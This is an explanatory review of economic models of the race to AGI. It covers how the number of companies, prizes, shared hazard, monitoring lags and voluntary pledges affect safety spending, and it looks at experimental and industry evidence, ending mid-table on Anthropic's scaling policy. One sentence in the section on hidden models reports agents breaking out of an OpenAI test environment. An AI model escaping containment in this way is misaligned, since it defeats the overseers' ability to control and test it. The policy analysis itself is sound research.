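### Racing for something not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of companies affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

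Once there are more than a critical number of companies, they all race, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. For example, suppose that arriving first is worth 100 to a company if all goes well, and that a catastrophe costs every company 150, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the winner's expected value is 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 40%.

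Now suppose that *p* is 30% with two companies and 50% with four. With two companies, the winner can expect to gain 25. With four, it can expect to lose 25, so all four would be better off if nobody reached AGI. But if leaving would neither slow the others nor make them more careful, a company that leaves can expect to lose 75, the same as one that stays and doesn't win. Staying gives it a one in four chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to 62.5, so it does better to stay.

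Dziuda made the same point to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would also hit companies that had left the race, she said, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This is the futility argument applied to a company that knows the race is a bad bet. It would explain why executives warn about AI and ask for common rules while investing billions in it. The critical number depends on how much risk a given amount of safety work removes, which nobody has measured, so it is unclear whether today's industry is above it.

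In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward. It lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer companies than the critical number and raises it when there are more. A plausible explanation is that when there are fewer, companies want AGI to arrive but have to wait longer if they do safety work, and more resources let them do that work with less waiting. When there are more, companies would rather AGI came late, which is a reason to go slowly, but one company gains little time by holding back if rivals with more resources will soon get there anyway.

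This complicates the popular proposal to limit developers' access to computing power. A limit would reduce the risk when there are many companies but could increase it when there are few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress.

The paper also studies two other policies that can help in some circumstances. If a company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals have a reason to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. A government could also enter the race with a publicly funded project that puts safety first. Extra competitors normally make the race worse, but a cautious one could win and build AGI more safely, and private companies would be more cautious in response. Companies might feel less of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity towards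 a public project than towards each other, and so take fewer risks to beat it.

### Are two rivals better than five?

A year earlier, one of the three authors reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but a catastrophe follows if the loosest restrictions cross a threshold that nobody knows in advance.

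Once one player loosens its restrictions, tighter restrictions elsewhere no longer reduce the risk. A player would only lower its own chance of winning by staying more careful, so it matches the loosest. Moderate caution can therefore last only if the most reckless player, the one that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe, accepts it. If a small advantage is likely to decide the competition, players become extremely reckless even when they all care far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning.

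In this model, the danger arises when there is a second competitor and shrinks as more join. With more players, one player's small step is less likely to decide who wins, but it raises the risk of catastrophe just as much, and the player suffers the catastrophe whether or not it would have won. Armstrong and colleagues instead assume that only the winner's carelessness matters, so a team with many rivals will probably never suffer from its own carelessness.

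Polborn's condition implies that two is the worst number of competitors only if the most reckless one values the prize less than it fears the catastrophe. Otherwise, three or more can be worse than two.

The better assumption for AI depends on the danger. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon does damage whether its developer finishes first or fifth, as in Polborn's model. If the main danger is losing control of the first AI that surpasses people, the winner's precautions matter most. Merging five developers into two would reduce the danger of losing control but might increase the danger from biological weapons.

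Polborn opens with the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later agreed to continue if the probability of this was below about three in a million, and the calculated probability was slightly lower. Polborn calls the idea that anyone could estimate the risk so precisely "pure fantasy". The calculations were right about the atmosphere, but a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954 released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted.

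### How much of the speed comes from competition?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much of the haste comes from the race for a prize and how much from the risk that each company's speed imposes on the others (the externality). In Gan's model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake.

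Gan borrows an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI developed at full speed goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then works out how the companies would behave if one cause of their haste disappeared. The 37-month figure below comes from his formula for arrival dates.

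| What the companies face | Computing power spent on capability | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize, with each counting a third of the risk it adds | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for the prize, with each counting all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A prize that doesn't depend on speed, with each counting a third of the risk | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
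| A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Neither cause alone comes close to producing the full race. Each reinforces the other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the risk it creates will take three times as much risk for the same improvement in its chance of winning. The contest's share of the danger therefore depends on which cause Gan removes first. It is 91% if he removes the contest first and 39% if he removes it second, an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average is 44%.

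These percentages do not measure the effect of competition in the real industry. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability, so that strength also reflects whatever the rest of the model fails to explain. Optimism about the risk could explain the same speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, companies would move that fast without any contest for the prize. An executive who sincerely thinks the risk is 5% may therefore choose this pace even without rivals.

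In Gan's model, more companies also make the race faster. Companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability when there are two of them, 50% when there are three and 95%, the maximum possible, when there are four. Gan assumes that adding a company does not add to the total risk at a given level of research. If it does, each company may slow down once there are more than three, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

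Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one company can achieve by holding back. With three companies, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company keeps if it loses. With four, the prize has to be more than eight times that amount. Below these thresholds, the others speed up.

### When skipping safety is good for everyone

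The models so far assume that companies work out their best choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume instead that companies copy whatever has worked for others. A company either follows safety procedures or skips them. Skipping them makes it *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has won.

When a large prize is within easy reach, companies that all skip safety collect prizes *s* times as fast but keep them only with probability 1 − *p*. As a group, they are better off than if they were all safe when *s*(1 − *p*) is above 1. Skipping safety can spread even when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, because an unsafe company beats every safe rival. A safe company gets half the prize against another safe company and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets *s*(1 − *p*) times half the prize against another unsafe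 company and *s*(1 − *p*) times the whole prize against a safe one. If the two kinds are equally common, safe companies do better only when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1/3.

If skipping safety makes a company one and a half times as fast, companies choose safety by themselves when the probability of a setback, *p*, is above 78%. When *p* is below 33%, everyone gains from taking the risk, and enforcing safety would only hold back progress. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that regulation helps only between these two thresholds, where companies would be better off if all were safe but copying successful rivals leads them to skip safety.

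Han and colleagues measure welfare only for the companies, however, and counting harm to the public would justify regulation at lower levels of risk. They report that their results also hold if a setback hits other companies in the race, but that still excludes people outside the race.

### What happens if an assumption fails

Most of these models assume that being first brings a large prize, that safety work slows development, and that a disaster hurts every developer. Each assumption may be only partly true of frontier AI.

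A smaller prize for the winner gives companies less reason to cut corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues by having every company promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Companies then have less to lose if a rival wins, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In the worked example above, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40% if the winner gives away half the prize to causes that the companies value as highly as their own success. If they regard these gifts as 40% as bad as a disaster, the risk falls only to 52%. Companies gain most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous, but a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

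*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead companies to deploy AI too early, but also too late if each waits to learn from a rival's mistakes.

The assumption that safety slows development is the easiest to question, because customers want AI that does what they ask. A reader of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues argued on the web forum LessWrong that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world.

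A small change to the model lets safety work recover half of the speed it takes away, for instance by making the product more reliable. The follower then has to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader can keep twice as much. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 70% to 40%. If safety work recovers all of the lost speed, there is no reason to cut it.

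But safety attracts customers only where they can notice it. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help strangers design a virus. Competition could therefore improve the safety that customers experience while reducing the safety that protects everyone else. Requiring more safety work can also fail to slow the race. In Gan's model, if every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, they respond by using 75% for capability research instead of 50%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

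*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe doesn't stop the race if the catastrophe would hit every player. The shared loss doesn't affect any player's decision about when to deploy, so making it worse doesn't deter anyone. In the invented example with four companies, suppose a catastrophe costs each of them 1,500 instead of 150. The winner then expects to lose 700 and each loser 750, so winning is still better by 50.

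If the loss fell only on the company that caused it, the winner in the original example could expect to lose 25 and the others would lose nothing, so nobody would want to win. Strict legal liability would move companies in that direction, at least for disasters small enough that the company could pay and courts would still function. The argument also depends on the risk being the same whoever wins. A company that can make its own AI safer still has a reason to do so, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and that reason is stronger when the possible disaster is worse.

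The models that let each developer choose only once also leave out developers' ability to respond to rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can race, pace or pause as they watch each other's progress, so each can choose to hold back only if the other does.

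## When could competing companies slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange and ask why an agreement is so hard to reach when both men seem to want the same thing.

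If they mean what they said, their companies are in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it were confident enough that the other would too. In September 2026, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia published a second model, in which companies respond to each other over time. They found conditions under which two profit-seeking companies would hold back without any law. Gan's model, from November, gives much less reason to expect voluntary restraint.

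### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the progress of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, the same speed as the threshold.

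A company's profit grows at rate *α* when its capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a lower rate *β* when its rival's does. Each company's profit therefore grows at *a* = *α* − *β* if both race, and at *ga* if both pace. Each company discounts future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose both companies are exactly at the threshold and the danger above it is constant, with disaster striking at a rate of *h* a year. A stream of profit that starts at 1 a year and shrinks at rate *k* is worth 1/*k* in total. If both companies race forever, discounting and danger shrink the value of future profits while growth raises it, so each company's future is worth

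1/(*r* − *a* + *h*).

If both pace forever, profits grow more slowly but nothing threatens them, so it is worth

1/(*r* − *ga*).

If *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, numbers invented for easy arithmetic, pacing is worth 1/0.35, or 2.86. Racing is worth more than pacing when *h* is 0.10 (1/0.30, or 3.33) and less when *h* is 0.25 (1/0.45, or 2.22). Racing and pacing are worth the same when *h* = (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 0.15 here.

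This comparison shows which outcome the companies would prefer if they could choose it together, but not whether each would stick to it. The paper gives two cut-offs for that. Pacing is stable when *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is again 0.15. Racing is stable when *h* is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. The second cut-off depends on *α* itself, not just on *α* − *β*, so the example needs a value for *α*. If *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, the second cut-off is 0.30.

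| Danger above the threshold (*h*) | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 2.86 | Only racing |
| 0.25 | 2.22 | 2.86 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.35 | 1.82 | 2.86 | Only pacing |

The cut-offs differ because a company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but avoids some damage from its rival's. A company acting alone loses the growth and still suffers the damage, so it will slow down only if the danger is greater. It must also be in the lead, because slowing a follower does not lower the frontier.

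Between the cut-offs, both companies do better if both slow down, but each will race if it expects the other to. In the paper's example, which uses different numbers, a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, then resumes racing once the rival has caught up. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. The loss is only 1.5%, but it still makes racing the better choice for that company.

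The first row of the table is the most worrying, because a danger of 0.10 a year is low only by the model's standards. It amounts to a 63% chance of disaster within ten years. The companies race anyway because racing adds 0.15 a year to the growth of their profits, which outweighs a 0.10 chance of losing them. They would turn down permanent pacing even if a court could enforce it, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, companies consider only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they counted any of the public's losses.

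### What makes pacing easier to sustain

Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs because a company that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cut-offs fall from 0.15 and 0.30 to 0.06 and 0.12. With a danger of 0.10, racing was the only stable outcome before the change, and now pacing is stable too. But if the danger starts at zero and rises gradually with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances at almost full speed.

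Companies that put off slowing down can lose the option. If they are already above the threshold, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and the danger continues while they wait. In the example with *h* at 0.25, waiting is better than racing only if safety will catch up within about 0.72 years (just under nine months). If it would take longer, both companies race forever, even if they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

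A leader that cooperates also has to let its rival catch up. In the arrangement Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader pauses or paces while the follower races, and the two pace together once they are tied. A leader may prefer to race a little further before waiting, so it can look unwilling to cooperate even when it is willing.

The threat of a race can also keep two companies to an agreement to slow down. Each company goes slowly as long as the other always has, and races forever if either one speeds up. Between the cut-offs, this threat is believable because racing is a stable outcome once it has begun.

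Companies can also cooperate in ways that endanger everyone. When profits grow fast enough that *α* exceeds *r* + *h*, both companies can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by staying on the threshold.

### When companies can't see each other's models

All this assumes that each company knows how capable the other's AI is, but a company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn about the model only when it is deployed.

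A company that secretly races while its rival paces goes unnoticed for a time *L*. By the time the rival responds, the cheater has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which the rival can't close because neither can go faster than full speed. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable. Between the cut-offs, pacing breaks down if the lag exceeds a maximum. Below the lower cut-off, pacing fails at any lag, and from the upper cut-off onwards, it survives any lag.

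The paper's formula implies that pacing in the worked example can hold with a lag of up to 2.8 years if *h* is 0.25, but only about seven months if *h* is 0.18, which is closer to the lower cut-off. These figures depend on invented inputs, but they show that the lag matters most where companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

Companies commonly have hidden models. METR's inspection of Anthropic in October 2026 found three that were better than anything the public had seen. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by hosting an evaluator such as METR. Their analysis probably understates this benefit, because it assumes that a model earns money and causes danger only after deployment. But the agents that broke out of an OpenAI test environment in July were dangerous during testing, and a model that speeds up research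 is valuable to its developer even before release.

Companies that can respond to a rival can use information about it to check whether it is keeping a promise. Knowing more about each other can therefore make them safer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* adds uncertainty about the rival's character. In its model, stopping is permanent, so a company that stops first can't restart if the other continues. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where neither would want to continue even if its rival had stopped. If the delay in finding out is long enough, there are stable outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, so they go further than they would with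 no delay.

The outcome then depends on how likely each company thinks its rival is to never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low, they always race until disaster. If it is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to the end. If it is high, two reasonable companies will almost never race forever. A company's reputation for recklessness can therefore prevent a slowdown even if the company isn't reckless.

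Better monitoring can sometimes make a joint slowdown harder. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can mean that each company loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither stops first. Even faster detection solves this problem. A monitoring system that is only partly effective could therefore be worse than none, although this result comes from a model in which stopping is permanent, and companies can restart a paused training run.

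### Why three companies race in Gan's model

Gan's three companies take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists when they race, and 69 months when they follow a common rule. Gan calls this stretch the takeoff period.

Gan's inputs are illustrative, and he takes the main ones from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The example supplies the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe, the number of companies, and the reduction in risk to about 40% under strict regulation. The group said that it was "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment and was using concrete numbers "for the sake of example". Gan adds his own assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months. The 18 and 69 months are therefore useful for comparing the effects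 of different incentives, not as forecasts.

In Gan's model, delay is valuable because it gives safety research time to work. A year of delay cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means more months with dangerous models in use. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay, where hazard is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. Companies slow down until that value no longer covers what the month costs them.

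A racing company that arrives a month earlier gains in two ways. It receives its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25% at Gan's discount rate. Its chance of winning the commercial prize also rises from 33.3% to about 35%. Since the prize is worth three times what each company keeps if it loses, the better odds raise its expected payoff by 2.5%, for a total gain of 2.75%.

The company counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, so it will give up the month only if delay cuts the total hazard by at least 8.25%, which is three times 2.75%.

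| Situation | Gain from arriving a month earlier | Share of added hazard counted | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 2.75% | One third | 8.25% |
| Racing, but counting all the hazard | 2.75% | All | 2.75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.25% | One third | 0.75% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | All | 0.25% |

Under a common rule, all three companies arrive together, so an earlier date doesn't change anyone's odds. The rule's only drawback is a longer wait for the payoff, so a delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by at least a 33rd of the reduction a racing company would require. Uncounted hazard and discounting together account for 0.75 of the racing company's 8.25 threshold. The contest accounts for the rest, partly because Gan set its strength to produce the assumed speed.

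The common rule leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, but development still finishes after 69 months because computing power keeps doubling and research has diminishing returns. Cutting capability research's share from 50% to 25% lengthens development only from 18 months to 22.

A shorter slowdown achieves much less. If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the best limit on research is 7.7% of computing power, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule is looser. By Gan's formulas, it would stretch development to about 48 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%.

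### What one company can achieve alone

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to keep the common pace would not last. At that pace, another month of delay cuts the hazard by only 0.25%, and any company free to choose would rather speed up. He also calculates what happens if one company keeps to a slower pace and the other two adjust.

| Restrained company's research share | Each rival's share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit |
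|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, the company almost gives up capability research. Its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. The company would finish about four years after its rivals and, by Gan's formulas, have about a 1% chance of winning the prize.

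Most of the improvement comes from removing the company's own share of the danger. If the rivals had ignored its restraint, the chance of disaster would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response lowers it by only about four more percentage points. This result depends on Gan's assumption that each company's AI contributes a third of the hazard. Armstrong and colleagues instead assume that only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. In that case, a company that drops out changes the risk only through its effect on its rivals.

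The second row is close to a proposal from the AI Futures Project, which would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Outside auditors with wide access to the companies would check compliance. Gan's 40% is for companies that still devote only 5% to safety, so the proposal should do better.

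The AI Futures Project also points out a weakness of fixed limits on research that applies to Gan's common rule. A fixed limit gains most of its extra time early, when AI is less capable. Time is worth more later, because the danger is greater and better AI can help with alignment. A rule that tightened as AI improved could reduce the risk further for the same delay, but each company in Gan's model has to choose a single share for the whole period.

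### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, open publication is the only measure that brings the companies to the common pace without a speed limit, because it removes both causes of haste. If all three companies publish their capability findings immediately, they work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest for the prize disappears. Each company's research also moves everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger by the same proportion, so each company weighs the whole hazard against the benefit of arriving earlier.

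Real publication would fall short of this. A company that published its findings late would have a head start until then. Companies would also keep some research private and compete on that. Findings would reach foreign developers too, which the model leaves out. Gan counts only the danger from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so he leaves out the help that open findings could give people who want to misuse AI.

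It is also unclear why a company would start publishing. Gan shows that a company would slow down if everyone published everything, but doesn't show that any company would choose to publish while its rivals kept their secrets. A law would probably have to require companies to publish.

The AI Futures Project uses the same incentive in a more limited way. It proposes that companies publish the results of research done with computing power reserved for safety. A regulator would then have less need to judge whether a project is really about safety, because a company that used this computing power for capability research would have to publish results that help its rivals.

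### What the White House Accord changes

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord does not slow the race in Gan's model, because each company still gains 2.75% from arriving a month earlier and still ignores two thirds of the hazard.

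The accord could make development safer at a given speed, for example if audits made safety research more productive. But the companies in Gan's model would speed up in response, as they do when a rule makes them spend more on safety. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed. But the companies would raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across the cases he tests, the faster race cancels only 26% to 34% of the gain.

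The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Gan points out that this would make the controls binding but still let each company decide how fast to move.

His model doesn't cover how well the audits would work, and it can't capture a benefit that Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests. If audits revealed the capabilities of a company's unreleased models to competitors, they would shorten the lag that makes secret racing attractive. The accord currently does little of this because it doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Requiring companies to disclose capabilities to the other signatories could encourage restraint more than the audits alone, if the danger is high enough for pacing to be stable.

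### Where Gan's calculation breaks down

Gan reports several cases in which his model can't reproduce the race it is meant to explain. If the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes companies choose to spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so rushing through it reduces exposure more. A company whose rivals spend 50% would do better either to nearly stop or to go at full speed.

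This is a problem because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength instead, companies in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff race at the maximum of 95%. The conclusion that they race too fast still holds, but the estimated speed changes.

The model also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because companies would then go past 50% without any prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the danger from AI. Those estimates also cover futures without a full-speed takeoff, so the figure for his model should be higher. Someone who accepts the surveys could still reasonably doubt that it is above 11.8%.

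### Restraint without law

Companies keep each other to a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model but abandon any pledge to do so in Gan's. Much of the difference comes from what happens after a company breaks its promise. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can see the cheating and start racing themselves, whereas Gan's choose a speed once and never respond, so a cheater gains a head start and loses nothing.

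In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause between two countries and finds that it can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. The pause gets harder to sustain over time because computing power keeps growing, so a cheater could reach the frozen frontier sooner. In his example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years. The pause can last about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither side would agree to pause at all. Companies that paused while their data centres kept growing would face the same problem.

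Companies will also find it easier to hold back if they expect customers to keep switching between them than if they expect whoever arrives first to keep the market. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that paces keeps earning profits, and nobody ever wins outright. In Gan's model, one winner gets half of the industry's final value, so a company loses much more by falling behind.

In both models, companies have little reason to slow down if they think the danger is small. Two companies race below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cut-off because both prefer to, and companies move at full speed below Gan's 11.8% even without a prize to compete for. Evidence that persuaded companies the danger was greater could therefore encourage voluntary restraint as much as better monitoring would.

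The companies would also have to agree on where the danger begins. Fudenberg and Koh assume that everybody can see the safety threshold, but no existing test shows whether a model is above it. A company that thinks its next model is safe will see no reason to wait, and a rival that disagrees will treat the release as cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning implies that this could set off the race both companies wanted to avoid.

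Antitrust law is another obstacle to an explicit agreement. The US Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and work on common standards case by case, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan thinks his results support treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices. He doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless, since limiting research also delays better products for customers.

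## What evidence shows competition changing what companies do?

The formal models show how competition could make companies careless, but not that it has. Showing that would require comparing what a company did with what it would have done without close rivals, which nobody can observe. The available evidence comes from a laboratory game, a scientific field with unusually good records, and companies' written policies and release decisions. In each case, something other than competition could explain at least part of the behaviour.

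### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them to play rival companies developing a technology. Han also worked on the model in which companies copy what has succeeded for others.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Players also earned a few points per round, more for unsafe choices than for safe ones.

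A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules make a little risk very attractive. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, that player wins by half a step, faces a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose unsafe, they tie and can expect only 6.8 points each.

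After dropouts, mostly people who ran out of time, Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 players in 172 pairs. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and they expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

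The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Its players chose the unsafe option somewhat more often, but they also took part at a different time and were a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe choices between the groups is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

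The findings about competition came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The statistical model the researchers had planned in advance gives a smaller effect that just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

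The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. This result is significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The versions differ only in whether they account for the player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that pools all situations, players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often, although this could be chance. Players also get ahead by choosing unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of the habits that led to it.

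The experiment cannot show how much competition matters because every player had a rival. A useful comparison group would play alone for the same prize, perhaps winning it by reaching a set number of steps before the game ended. If these players chose the unsafe option almost as often, the prize and the extra points would explain most of the behaviour.

Players may also have copied each other to retaliate, or because they used each other's choices as a guide to how to play. The setback hurt only the winner, so the game leaves out harm to others. People playing for £2 may behave differently from executives with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. Han received funding for the project from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, but the researchers prominently reported that their own predictions had failed.

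### Racing to publish first

Structural biology, unlike the experiment, includes a group of people who do the same work with less reason to race. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and gain prestige by publishing a structure first. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records standard measures of each structure's quality.

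The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. The most promising structures attracted more competing teams, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

Important proteins may be harder to study, which could also explain why their structures are of lower quality. Hill and Stein therefore also looked at scientists in large publicly funded consortia, whose careers depend less on publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a structure's promise and its lower quality was weaker, as we would expect if racing is part of the cause.

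In an earlier paper on the same field, Hill and Stein found that teams that lose a race receive only about 20% fewer citations for their papers than the winners do. If an advantage that small can make careful scientists hurry, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars could plausibly do the same to AI companies.

The comparison with AI is loose, however. A poor protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, and they can correct it later. AI companies sell a product, so they have reputational and legal reasons to be careful that scientists don't have. Hill and Stein provide good evidence that competition can lower quality in skilled technical work, but we can't infer from their results how large the effect is at a frontier developer.

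### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most direct evidence from the industry is a safety framework in which a company cites competition as a reason for promising less. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that until February 2026 Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that commitment and attributed the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

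Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that any company whose AI can dramatically speed up AI research should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, and outside review. It says it can't by itself guarantee that such advanced AI is safe.

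An appendix lists what Anthropic still promises to do, which depends on its competitors. "Highly capable" here means able to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
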